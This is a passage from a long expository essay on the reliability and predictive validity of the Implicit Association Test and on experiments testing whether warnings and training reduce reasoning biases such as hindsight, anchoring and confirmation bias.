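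Calculating a margin of error from a correlation also requires knowing how widely scores vary. Slides from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville give Project Implicit's 2016 results for the race test, in which 73% of White test-takers showed a preference for White people, 16% showed no preference and 11% showed a preference for Black people. If "no preference" means a score between −0.15 and 0.15, a bell curve with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.49 fits those shares.

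The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the retest correlation. With a standard deviation of 0.49 and a retest correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.35, so the 95% margin is about 0.68 in either direction. Anna's score of 0.46 is therefore compatible with anything from −0.22 (a slight preference for Black people) to 1.14 (a very strong preference for White people). If the retest correlation were 0.2, the margin would be 0.86.

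The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how Anna would score if she took the test again. She would have a bit more than a 25% chance of getting "moderate" a second time, about a 32% chance of "strong", and about a 17% chance of "slight". She would also have about a 16% chance of showing no preference and an 8% chance of showing a preference for Black people. About two-thirds of all White test-takers would get a different label the second time, counting a slight preference for one group and a slight preference for the other as different labels. These estimates come from a simple model that leaves out the tendency of scores to drift towards zero with practice.

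Cummins and Hussey found narrower margins by another method. They took data from thousands of people who had taken the IAT on Project Implicit and resampled each person's responses 2,000 times to see how much the score varied. At a score of 0.35, where "moderate" begins, the 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 0.68. At a score of zero it ran from −0.38 to 0.38, so even a person scored as having "no preference" could have a moderate preference in either direction. This method captures only the noise within one sitting, which is why its margins are about half of those based on retests. The wider retest margins are the relevant ones when the score is used to measure a lasting trait.

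Whether a low retest correlation is a fault depends on whether the test is supposed to measure something stable or something that changes. Project Implicit compares these possibilities to height and hunger. Two very different measurements of an adult's height mean that something is wrong with the ruler, while hunger changes from hour to hour. John Jost, a defender of the test, compares IAT scores to blood pressure readings in *The IAT Is Dead Long Live the IAT* (2019). But doctors take several readings before they diagnose high blood pressure, and most people take the IAT once. In one study of associations with alcohol, averaging eight tests taken over two years raised the retest reliability to 0.89. For the race test, averaging eight sittings would reduce Anna's margin from 0.68 to about 0.24, which is still too wide to separate "slight" from "moderate" with any confidence.

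Project Implicit agrees that a single score can't diagnose anybody. Its *About the IAT* advises against using the test to hire employees or choose jurors, and recommends it as a starting point for reflection. Measurement critics seem to accept this advice, but Replication Index's *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback* argues that disclaimers don't undo the impression a personal label creates. Readers who have just been told they have a "strong automatic preference" will probably remember the label better than the caveat.

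The IAT can't measure one person's bias reliably, but it can measure a group's average more precisely because random errors mostly cancel out. With 400 people like those above, the margin around their average score would be about 0.05. The test can therefore show that White test-takers as a group favour White names, or that two groups differ.

People's first IAT score tends to be further from zero than their later ones. Averaging across people doesn't remove this error, because they share it. If a company tests its staff before and after a training course, their average measured bias will probably fall even if the course did nothing. Greenwald and colleagues recommend either a comparison group that takes both tests without the course, or a practice test for everyone beforehand.

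Scores may also share an error in the position of zero. Hart Blanton and four co-authors argued in 2015 that the real point of no preference on the race test lies about half a standard deviation above a score of zero. On the bell curve above, that would cut the share of White test-takers with a preference for White people from 73% to about 54%. Dario Cvencek and colleagues answered with 36 studies of 9,808 people. They used a theory that a person's associations fit together, so a woman who associates herself with women, and women with good things, should also associate herself with good things. Some of the theory's predictions hold only if a score of zero means no difference, and in their data the zero point was almost exactly where it should be. This is good evidence that zero is in the right place on IATs in general, but weaker evidence for the race test, because the studies covered a wide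 variety of topics.

### What the score reflects

Suppose Anna took the test many times and her average settled at 0.46. It still wouldn't be obvious what she had learned about herself.

A test-taker who finds it easier to pair White faces with pleasant words may like White people more. Or she may know, as everyone around her does, that her society treats Black people worse and portrays them less kindly, and this knowledge may be enough to make that pairing easier. According to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite tool for measuring implicit bias is still mired in controversy*, people have long been told that their scores show a preference, but the test may be measuring this knowledge or some complicated mixture of the two.

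Project Implicit says the IAT is meant to measure associations that a person may not endorse and may even reject. A high score therefore isn't proof of dislike. On this view, it doesn't much matter whether an association came from the person's own experience or from television, since it could influence them either way. That is reasonable if scores correlate with unequal treatment, which is a separate question.

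Some results suggest that personal preferences contribute heavily to IAT scores, at least for some topics. In an IAT about the 2000 American presidential election, scores correlated at nearly 0.8 with people's stated preference between Bush and Gore. Supporters of both men had seen the same campaign, so common knowledge can't explain why their scores differed. The correlation with stated attitudes was only 0.36 for race and 0.17 for age. Greenwald and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the figure for race would rise to about 0.47 with perfectly precise measures, which would still leave much of the variation in scores unexplained by stated attitudes.

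In the 2016 figures, 41% of Black test-takers had a preference for White people and 34% had a preference for Black people. These scores are hard to explain by cultural knowledge alone or by liking for one's own group alone. If the test measured only knowledge of the surrounding culture, Black test-takers should score much like White Americans, and they don't. If it measured only liking for one's own group, it would be odd for more of them to favour White people than Black people.

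Michael Olson and Russell Fazio tried to separate people's own attitudes from associations absorbed from their culture by replacing the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like". This personalised IAT is meant to direct people towards their own feelings. Jost replies that the standard version has performed better on measures of test quality, though a more consistent test doesn't necessarily measure what it is meant to.

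Familiarity is a third explanation. White students know more people called Katie than people called Latisha, people tend to like what they know, and unfamiliar names may take longer to sort. Greenwald and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 1998 and answered it with their first experiment, in which students sorted faster when flower and instrument words shared a key with "pleasant", even though the insect and weapon words were more common in English. Familiarity therefore can't explain all IAT results, but it can explain some, because people will appear to dislike a category they don't know at all. Greenwald and colleagues now advise researchers to use only familiar categories, though the individual names needn't be familiar as long as people can sort them easily.

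Finally, part of the score may reflect skill at the task. Some people may be better at switching between two rules, whatever the rules are about. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* compares the problem to two thermometers in direct sunlight, which agree closely because the sun distorts both. Two versions of the IAT may likewise agree because they are nearly the same task, not because either measures bias well. There is a hint of this in the 2003 study of scoring methods, where the older methods, which were more sensitive to people's general speed, sometimes had higher internal consistency than the D score.

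Schimmack also reanalysed data on several indirect measures of racial bias and several questionnaires. The factor shared by the indirect measures correlated at about 0.8 with the factor shared by the questionnaires. If that estimate is right, little of what the indirect measures share can be a separate unconscious attitude that people can't report, which fits the finding that people can predict their own scores. Greenwald and colleagues have partly conceded this point. In 2021 they recommended using "implicit" to mean only that a test measures something indirectly, not that the person is unaware of it. Many people who take the test still think it reveals something about their unconscious.

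### Faking and other indirect measures

One of the IAT's original attractions was that people might find it hard to hide a preference on it. In the 1998 experiments, students reported strong preferences on questionnaires about flowers and insects (an average effect of 1.68 standard deviations) but very weak ones about race (0.30). Their IAT effects differed much less, at 1.50 for flowers and insects and 1.13 for race. Students hiding their views about race would produce this pattern, but so would students who felt little difference between the groups and had picked up the associations elsewhere.

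Faking a score isn't difficult in principle. If Anna took an extra eighth of a second over each response in blocks 3 and 4, her score would drop to about zero. The scoring rules wouldn't exclude those responses, because they remove only very fast and extremely slow ones. Project Implicit lists deliberate strategies among the things that can change a result. Inzlicht's *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle* quotes a review that found no compelling evidence that implicit measures are less affected than questionnaires by people's wish to look good. It is less clear how often people fake. Someone taking the test alone at home has little reason to, but an employee whose manager will see the result has a good one.

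Other indirect measures avoid some features of the sorting task. In evaluative priming, people see a face or name and then classify a word as good or bad, and researchers measure whether the face or name speeds up one answer or the other. In the affect misattribution procedure, people see a face briefly and then judge whether an unfamiliar symbol is pleasant, on the theory that their feeling about the face will influence that judgement.

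Cummins and Hussey accept that implicit measures correlate weakly with one another at best, and suspect that they mostly measure different things despite sharing a name. Noise may partly explain the weak correlations, since two tests that each had a retest reliability of 0.50 would correlate at only about 0.50 even if they measured exactly the same bias. The IAT was the most precise of the six measures Cummins and Hussey compared. The share of people whose bias it could distinguish from zero was 49 percentage points higher than for the misattribution procedure and 58 points higher than for evaluative priming, so switching to either of those would make feedback to individuals even less reliable.

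## What implicit bias scores predict about behaviour

An imprecise test can still be useful if people who score higher also treat others less fairly. To check this, researchers give people an IAT and then observe their behaviour, such as how they rate job applicants of different races. The correlation between score and behaviour is the test's predictive validity. If it is close to zero, managers can learn almost nothing about their hiring decisions from their own scores.

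### Three averages

In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues combined 184 samples with 14,900 people and found an average correlation of 0.274 between scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and behaviour. Self-reported attitudes predicted behaviour better, with an average correlation of 0.361 in the 156 samples that included them. But the samples covered many topics, including consumer brands and elections, on which people have little reason to hide their views. In the 32 samples about behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT's average correlation was about 0.24, and it predicted behaviour significantly better than self-reports did. The University of Washington, where Greenwald worked, announced that the test also beat self-reports for gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and age, but in their abstract the researchers reported a significant advantage only for race.

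*Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* (2009) reanalysed two influential studies and found that adding IAT scores made predictions of people's behaviour only very slightly more accurate. The original results also weakened or changed with different statistical methods and handling of outliers.

In 2013 Frederick Oswald and four colleagues, including the measurement critics Blanton and Jaccard, published a meta-analysis limited to racial and ethnic bias. The average correlation for race was about 0.15, and the IAT predicted behaviour no better than simple questionnaires did. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, including Greenwald, published a larger meta-analysis of 217 research reports and about 36,000 people. The average correlation for behaviour towards social groups was 0.10.

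| Meta-analysis | Average correlation | Variance in behaviour explained | Chance that an above-average scorer behaves with above-average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, all topics | 0.27 | 7.5% | 59% |
| Greenwald and colleagues, Black–White behaviour | 0.24 | 5.6% | 58% |
| Oswald and colleagues, race | 0.15 | 2.2% | 55% |
| Kurdi and colleagues, social groups | 0.10 | 1% | 53% |

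The variance explained is the correlation squared. The figures in the last column are calculated assuming that scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, and a test that predicted nothing would give 50%. Suppose a company tests 1,000 managers and sends the 500 with the highest scores on a course. With a correlation of 0.10, about 266 of them would be in the half of managers whose behaviour is more biased, compared with about 250 if the company chose the 500 at random.

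The averages differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Greenwald and two colleagues later pointed out that the 2009 analysis included only correlations that theory predicted would be positive, whereas Oswald's team also included some without a clear prediction. The narrower selection makes sense for testing a theory, but an employer wants to know how well implicit bias scores predict behaviour in general, including where the theory makes no clear prediction. Researchers have also found signs of publication bias in the early studies on race, which would have raised the older averages.

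Study design also matters a great deal. Kurdi's team found an average correlation of 0.37 in the few studies with all the features that favour a strong correlation, such as a behavioural measure that directly compares two groups, and 0.02 in studies with none of them. The choice of test also matters. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023), Axt, Buttrick and Feng compared four indirect measures across 250 outcomes and more than 100,000 people. The best predictor was a version of the IAT that measures associations with only one group.

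### Opponents run a study together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and commit to the method before they see the results. The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project made the link between implicit racial bias and discrimination one of its main topics. Axt, Connor and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*.

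The 13 authors included the well-known sceptics Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had co-written the 2013 meta-analysis with Oswald. On the other side, Jordan Axt had worked on the 2019 meta-analysis with Kurdi, and Michelangelo Vianello had published a defence of the IAT against Ulrich Schimmack's criticism. Some others are harder to assign to a side. Eric Uhlmann co-wrote the favourable 2009 meta-analysis but later became a critic of this line of research. Adam Hahn had found that people can predict their own IAT scores, and Richard Petty had co-developed the flexible correction model.

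The participants were 2,114 White Americans. They took four indirect tests (the standard race IAT, a single-category IAT about Black people, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure), filled in four questionnaires about their racial attitudes, and did four tasks meant to reveal discrimination:

- In the trust game, a player decides how much money to hand to a partner, who may or may not return some of it.
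- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses.
- In the Judgment Bias Task, which Axt's McGill Intergroup Cognition Lab uses to study bias in social judgement, people accept or reject candidates on the basis of profiles that show their qualifications and their faces.
- The analysis code abbreviates the fourth task to "ret", which probably stands for résumé evaluation.

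Axt and colleagues treated the four tasks as imperfect measures of one underlying tendency to discriminate, and estimated how well people's attitudes predicted that tendency after allowing for measurement error. Questionnaires explained about 45% of the variance in it. The indirect tests explained about 2.5% that the questionnaires didn't.

Both percentages refer to variance in the underlying tendency, not in what people did in any single task. The behavioural measures had weak internal reliability, so a person who favoured White people on one occasion often didn't on the next. If a task correlated with the underlying tendency at, for illustration, 0.3, the 45% would shrink to about 4% of the variance in that task, and the 2.5% to about 0.2%. Replication Index reports raw correlations between the race IAT and the four behaviours of 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, roughly in line with the meta-analyses.

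The 45% may also overstate how well the questionnaires predict behaviour. Someone who wants to look fair can give fair-sounding answers and then make fair-looking choices in a game that is obviously about race. That would strengthen the correlation even if the same person behaves differently when nobody is watching.

Some evidence supported the idea that automatic reactions matter more when people can't or don't want to override them. The indirect tests predicted behaviour somewhat better among participants with low executive function (the ability to control one's attention and impulses) and among those with little motivation to control their prejudice. However, Kurdi's team looked for a similar pattern in 2019 and found that the IAT predicted controllable and uncontrollable behaviour about equally well, so the idea is worth further study but not yet established.

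The researchers offer two readings of their results. The optimistic one is that indirect tests correlate reliably with discrimination and add something that questionnaires miss, even in a study that sceptics helped to design. The pessimistic one is that they add very little, and that asking people directly works far better. All the researchers agree that the next step is to study organisations in which people have to justify their decisions. Games between strangers can't establish what happens there, and results may well differ between settings. In Italian schools, for instance, maths teachers' implicit bias scores correlate with the grades they give immigrant pupils.

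### Whether the tests add anything of their own

Schimmack objected to the analysis in December 2025, when the study was still a preprint. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (Replication Index, 2025), he points out that evaluative priming shared less than 1% of its variance with the model's "implicit" factor, and the misattribution procedure about 6%. The factor therefore rested almost entirely on the two IATs, which are nearly the same task. Scores on the two may agree partly because both reflect people's skill at sorting, or their caution. *New study challenges the core assumption...* (Dolan, 2026) reports an analysis of over 100,000 test sessions in which people's caution affected their scores more than their associations did.

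The published model assumes that the two IATs have nothing in common except implicit bias, and it gives a correlation of 0.41 between implicit and self-reported attitudes. When Schimmack instead assumed that the IAT and the misattribution procedure were equally valid, the correlation rose to 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.92. The two kinds of attitude would then overlap heavily but not completely.

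Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, explains how a test can seem to measure something new when it doesn't. He simulated 1,000 people whose behaviour depended on a single attitude, and measured that attitude with a fairly good questionnaire and a worse reaction-time test. When he entered both measures together, each predicted behaviour, with coefficients of 0.19 for the questionnaire and 0.10 for the test. The test helped only because the questionnaire was imperfect, so a second imperfect measure of the same attitude could capture some of what it missed.

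Feraco then added a general attitude factor to the model of the real data. The separate effect of the implicit factor fell to about 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. His simulation is convincing, but this reanalysis is less so. The model in his posted code estimates five paths from only three correlations, so many different sets of values would fit the data equally well. The separate effect may be close to zero, but his model can't establish this.

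If the goal is only to predict discrimination, it hardly matters whether the 2.5% comes from a separate unconscious attitude or from a second measurement of the attitude people report. The difference matters more when people are told their scores, because if the IAT mostly measures an attitude they can already report, a score will seldom reveal a bias they didn't know about.

### Small biases over many decisions

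Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and Brian Nosek replied to the low averages in 2015 by arguing that small effects can still matter to society, because they can affect many people, or the same person repeatedly. Suppose a company has five rounds of promotion, and each round promotes 50% of group A and 48% of group B, a small difference. If 10,000 people start in each group, about 313 from group A reach the top and about 255 from group B, which is 18% fewer.

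The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a gap in how the two groups fare, which a correlation with IAT scores doesn't establish. The correlation only describes how decision-makers differ from each other. If managers with high scores treated Black and White applicants equally, while managers with low scores favoured Black applicants, the correlation would be positive even though nobody was discriminating against Black applicants. Reanalyses of some laboratory studies have found roughly this pattern. Participants may have been trying to look good, in which case they might behave differently at work, but we still couldn't infer the size of the gap at work from the laboratory correlation.

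Small biases also add up only if they point the same way. If one interviewer favours group A and the next favours group B, much of the effect cancels out. The accumulation argument is therefore a good reason to take a small measured gap in promotions seriously, but a much weaker reason to do the same for a small correlation with a test score.

### The bias of crowds

Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed in 2017 that implicit bias scores describe places better than individuals. On this view, which they called the "bias of crowds", a score mostly reflects the associations that a person's surroundings bring to mind at that moment. One person's score changes a lot from one sitting to the next, but the average score of a county or country stays fairly stable. Individual scores also barely predict individual behaviour, while average scores correlate with many regional inequalities,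 including Black–White differences in infant health and police use of lethal force against Black Americans. Southern regions that once relied heavily on slavery also have higher average scores today.

In 2020, Paul Connor and Ellen Evers offered a simpler explanation: averaging cancels out the noise in individual scores. For example, suppose that only 2% of the variation in scores lies between counties. With 50 test-takers per county, two sets of county averages would correlate at about 0.5, which is no better than individuals' scores on two tests. With 1,000 per county, they would correlate at about 0.95. Averages over many people would therefore be stable even if bias were an ordinary trait of individuals and some places just had slightly more biased residents.

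In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) replied that they agreed with nearly all of this, including that bias varies across both people and situations and that averaging removes the noise. It is therefore rather unclear which of the model's predictions its critics would deny. In 2023 the Adversarial Collaboration Project gave Connor and Maximilian Primbs an award to test the model together.

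Regional correlations are also hard to interpret because places differ in many ways at once. A county with high scores and poor health among Black infants may also be poorer and more segregated, and poverty or segregation could explain both the scores and the poor health. But if Payne and his colleagues are even partly right, it is odd to tell one resident their score, since much of what it measures isn't particular to them.

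### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

All of the evidence so far is correlational. To find out whether the associations behind a score cause discrimination, researchers have to change them and see whether behaviour changes too. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change such associations on race and other topics such as addiction. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare many procedures at once even if no single study tested them all.

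Scores changed, usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, but behaviour hardly changed at all. The researchers found signs that even this small change in scores was an overestimate. The procedures that changed scores most paired concepts, gave people a goal or motive, or strained their mental resources. Most studies involved one short session and measured only short-term change.

Forscher and colleagues also tested whether procedures change behaviour by changing IAT scores, which is called mediation. For example, a course might lower people's IAT scores, and the lower scores might then make them treat applicants more fairly. If behaviour changes this way, procedures that change scores more should also change behaviour more, but the researchers found no such pattern.

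This is strong evidence against a large causal effect, but it can't rule out a small one. If the whole correlation of 0.10 were causal, lowering scores by 0.3 standard deviations would improve behaviour by only 0.03 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. The failure to find mediation therefore doesn't prove that the associations are harmless, but an employer would gain very little from a course with an effect that small.

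Awareness can still change people's decisions without changing their scores. Gawronski (2022) argues that bias on an implicit test differs from implicit bias in behaviour, and reserves the term "implicit bias" for cases where people respond to someone differently because of race or gender without realising it. Anna, whose D score was 0.46, might learn that she rates Black applicants lower than equally qualified White ones. She could then cover the names on application forms, or write down her criteria before reading them. Her decisions could become fairer even if her associations and score stayed the same. A course could also lower her score for an afternoon without changing how she hires.

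## Experiments on warnings and training against reasoning errors

Errors such as anchoring and hindsight bias offer a relatively easy test of whether awareness helps, because researchers can measure them without a disputed tool like the Implicit Association Test (IAT) and people have little reason to reject a warning about them.

### Warnings about hindsight and anchoring

Hindsight bias can make people unfair to the person who made a decision. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a manager who hires someone the company dismisses a year later. Senior management looks back, finds several "warning signs", and gives the manager a poor evaluation.

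Baruch Fischhoff tested whether a warning reduces this bias in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), a technical report that became a journal article the next year. He used two-option questions from almanacs and encyclopedias, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Some people saw only the questions and estimated how likely a given answer was to be right. Others saw the correct answer circled and tried to respond as they would have without it. They greatly overestimated what they would have known. For example, people who hadn't seen the answer gave a 13% probability to Aladdin being Chinese, the correct answer, while those who had seen it thought they would have given 32%.

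In the last experiment, Fischhoff warned 36 people about the bias. He described it, gave an example with figures, explained why it happens, and asked them to "please do everything you can to avoid this bias". He also advised them to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed right, and not to overcorrect. He asked another group only to work hard.

| Group | Average probability given to the correct answer |
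|---|---|
| Didn't see the answer | 52.6% |
| Saw the answer | 62.2% |
| Saw the answer and a request to work hard | 61.8% |
| Saw the answer and the warning | 63.1% |

The bias was about 10 percentage points with or without the warning. The comparison is imperfect because people chose their own sessions and the first row comes from an earlier experiment, but a warning that removed most of the bias would have produced a clear difference. The warned participants knew the direction of the bias and had an example of its size, and this knowledge still didn't help. Fischhoff's explanation is that people immediately fit a new fact into everything else they know, and then can't work out what they would have thought without it.

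Warnings did slightly better against anchoring. In *Basic Anchoring and Its Antecedents*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked students to guess how many doctors the local phone book listed. Most first copied down a supposedly random ID number between 1928 and 1935 and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors. Students who saw no ID number guessed 219 on average.

In one experiment with 408 students, seven groups also received a warning. The simplest version said that "a number in people's heads can influence their answers to subsequent questions" and added "please be careful not to have this contamination effect happen to you". Three groups also learned, before comparing the ID number with the number of doctors, that it would push their guesses up. They averaged 487, 501 and 539. Another group, which guessed before receiving its warning, averaged 745. If 745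 is typical of people without a warning, the ID number raised guesses by about 526, from 219, and the three warnings removed between 39% and 49% of that increase. This estimate is rough because the differences between the groups that saw an ID number could mostly be due to chance, but all of those groups still guessed far more than 219.

One group received a false warning that large numbers make people guess too low. Its average guess was 641, higher than the averages of the three groups given the correct warning. This fits Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model, except that here the researchers supplied the wrong theory.

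The students also thought the ID number had influenced other people more than themselves. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant no effect, they rated its influence on others at 5.53 and on themselves at 5.23. The type of warning changed their beliefs about its influence on others but not on themselves. In a smaller experiment, offering a prize for the most accurate answer didn't noticeably reduce anchoring either, so the anchoring probably wasn't due to lack of effort.

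Warnings may work better when people come up with the anchor themselves. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka might start from that of water and adjust downwards, and can easily notice themselves doing it. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (Epley and Gilovich, 2005) found that a warning made people adjust further from anchors like this, but not from numbers that someone else had provided. The experiment included only 48 people.

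Explaining a bias has also worked in at least one other case. Fischhoff describes an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues in which people received invented scores for their ability to recognise real suicide notes. Many still believed the scores after learning that they were fake. Discussing why such impressions persist and how to weaken them largely removed the false belief.

### Considering the opposite

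People warned against a reasoning error may also need to know what to do instead. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases occur because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments with a total of 150 people.

In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluated research on whether it deters murder. People usually find more faults in a study when they dislike its conclusion. The researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The request to be unbiased did little, but considering the opposite results reduced the bias considerably. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions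 of someone's personality, showed the same pattern.

People who try to be fair have to detect their own unfairness, and introspection is a poor way to do so. The question about opposite results avoids this difficulty by giving people a task that makes them think of objections they would otherwise have missed. They can do the task without noticing a bias or estimating its size.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, give a similar account of anchoring. When people consider whether a used car is worth some high price, they think of reasons why it might be, such as its low mileage. They still have those reasons in mind when they make their own estimate. Someone who has read a warning can lower the estimate, but is still working from the same one-sided set of facts. Listing reasons why the price is wrong brings other facts to mind. When Mussweiler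 and his colleagues had experts list such reasons, the anchor had less effect on their estimates.

In their second experiment, the effects of the anchor and of the list were additive. Listing objections may therefore push an estimate back without stopping the anchor from influencing it. If so, someone the anchor hadn't affected could list objections and end up wrong in the other direction.

Fischhoff's result complicates the contrast between warnings and procedures, because his warning also advised people to think about how the wrong answer might have fitted. But that was one piece of advice near the end of long instructions, and nobody checked whether people followed it. By contrast, the car experts had to produce their reasons, and the death penalty participants had a specific question to ask at each step. Hindsight bias may also be harder to correct, because a person who knows the right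 answer has to imagine not knowing it.

### Games and videos

In 1982 Fischhoff distinguished four levels of debiasing: warning people about a bias, telling them its direction, giving them feedback, and giving them extended training with feedback and coaching. Training can combine all of these, and *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds of training that used different mixtures. An American intelligence research agency funded the work and chose six biases that it thought affected its analysts.

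One kind of training was a 30-minute video that defined three biases, showed actors committing them, and suggested strategies such as considering other explanations. The other was a computer game that took about an hour. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgements from limited evidence. After each level, experts explain the biases, the player estimates how biased their own answers were, and the game shows how biased they actually were. The player then practises on new problems and gets immediate feedback.

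The researchers ran two experiments, each covering three biases, and randomly assigned people to the game or the video. In total, 481 people completed the laboratory sessions. They took a test of bias before training, another immediately afterwards, and a third online 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. Each test had different questions.

The games reduced average bias scores by 46% in the first experiment and 32% in the second, and the videos reduced them by 19% and 26%. At the final test, the reductions were still 35% and 24% for the games, and 20% and 19% for the videos. The table gives the reduction for each bias as an effect size, in standard deviations.

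| Bias | Game, at once | Game, weeks later | Video, at once | Video, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection (assuming others think as one does) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness (judging probability by resemblance) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

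The games did clearly better on four of the six biases. For anchoring, the two kinds of training worked equally well. For representativeness, the game had a small advantage at first when the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but none 12 weeks later.

These are large effects for a single session, but neither experiment had an untrained group. Some of the improvement could come from having taken the test before, or from trying harder after an hour of being told about mistakes. In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025) similarly criticise an earlier training study in their field because its participants may have learned from the first test rather than from the workshop. This objection applies less to the difference between the games and the videos, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

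The fall in the blind spot is also hard to interpret, because people who have just heard that everybody underestimates their own bias know to rate themselves as more biased, whether or not their decisions have improved.

Whether training transfers to new problems matters because few decisions at work look like those in a game. Experts often fail to apply a skill outside their usual work. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. To test transfer, they measured confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, only three of which the game had covered. Right after training, bias fell by 0.78 standard deviations on the familiar kinds and 0.79 on the others. Eight weeks later, the reductions were 0.24 and 0.65. Participants therefore learned more than the answers to particular puzzles, but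 all six kinds were questionnaire problems, and participants knew the study was about their judgement.

### A test the students didn't know about

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the training would carry over to a more realistic decision. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, they gave the confirmation bias game to 290 graduate students in three professional programmes. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their courses, without knowing that it was connected to the training. Some played the game before solving the case and others played it afterwards.

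In the case, Carter Racing, a team must decide whether to enter a race despite a history of engine failures. It is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the story and the prize money encourage students to favour racing, but a careful reading of the data shows that the engine will almost certainly fail.

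Trained students were 29% less likely than untrained students to choose to race. For example, if 70 of every 100 untrained students chose to race, about 50 of every 100 trained students would. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the effect was as strong after six weeks or more as after 11 days. Trained students were also less confident in their choices.

Because the students didn't know about the connection, they had no reason to give the answer the researchers wanted. This makes the test much better than one given straight after a lesson. However, the course timetable, not a random draw, decided who trained first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The difference in their answers remained after the researchers adjusted for age, work experience, grades, admissions test scores and a measure of reflective thinking, which makes this explanation less likely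 but doesn't rule it out.

Another problem is that the unbiased choice in this case was also the cautious one, so a student whom the game had made generally more hesitant would also refuse to race. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, which the researchers take as a sign of less confirmation bias. But students who had decided against racing for any reason would write fewer arguments for it. A second case, in which the first impression was correct and the bold choice was best, would show whether training improves judgement or only makes people more cautious.

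In an article for PsyPost, *Rewiring decision making*, the researchers acknowledge that they have only one field experiment, that others need to repeat it in different areas, and that they don't know why this training transferred better than earlier kinds.

### Training professionals

Two studies from 2025 tested training on professionals who make consequential judgements. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained more than half of the experts who assess one European country's risks of floods, terrorism and other disasters. They also trained master's students in related subjects. The session took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture on biases and a group exercise using the Carter Racing case. The final analysis included 56 analysts and 116 students.

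Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in both groups, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. After training, the analysts still gave the biased answer more than a third of the time, and the students more than 45%. People also rated themselves slightly more biased than before, but those whose self-ratings changed most weren't the ones whose bias fell most. The experiment can't establish whether the training's effects last or extend to real risk assessments, because it had no untrained group and the second test was on the same day with similar questions.

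Borowa and colleagues recruited 36 students and software practitioners in pairs that had built a system together. The first two pairs served as a trial run, leaving 16 for the main analysis. One randomly chosen member of each pair attended a workshop of about an hour on anchoring, confirmation bias and optimism bias, while the other, as a control, took a break. The workshop taught participants to list several solutions, name at least one drawback of each, and name at least one risk. Both members then separately suggested improvements to their system while thinking aloud. The researchers classified each argument as biased or unbiased without knowing who had made it.

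In the control group, 49.9% of arguments were biased, compared with 23.1% in the workshop group. Signs of anchoring and optimism bias fell significantly, but the drop in confirmation bias could have been due to chance. Workshop participants made about a third fewer biased arguments and twice as many unbiased ones. If they had made only as many unbiased arguments as the control group, their biased share would have been about 39%, so more than half of the drop in that share came from the additional unbiased arguments.

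The measure also overlaps with what the workshop taught. The researchers classified an argument as anchored if someone recommended a solution without giving facts or considering alternatives, and the workshop had just taught people to list alternatives. A programmer could mention two other databases, stick with their original choice, and still get a better score. The researchers did not check whether the workshop led to better software designs or whether its effects lasted beyond the day. The control group did not attend a different workshop, so any session that made people think harder about software design might have helped.

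One pair's results suggest that knowing about biases may not be enough to avoid them. The student from the workshop group had already read Daniel Kahneman's popular book on biases and seemed confident about the subject, but 45% of that student's arguments were biased, compared with 25% of the untrained partner's. One student is weak evidence, and the trained member of another pair also did worse than their partner, having tried to discuss 19 decisions in the half hour, compared with the partner's nine.

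### Which part of the training did the work

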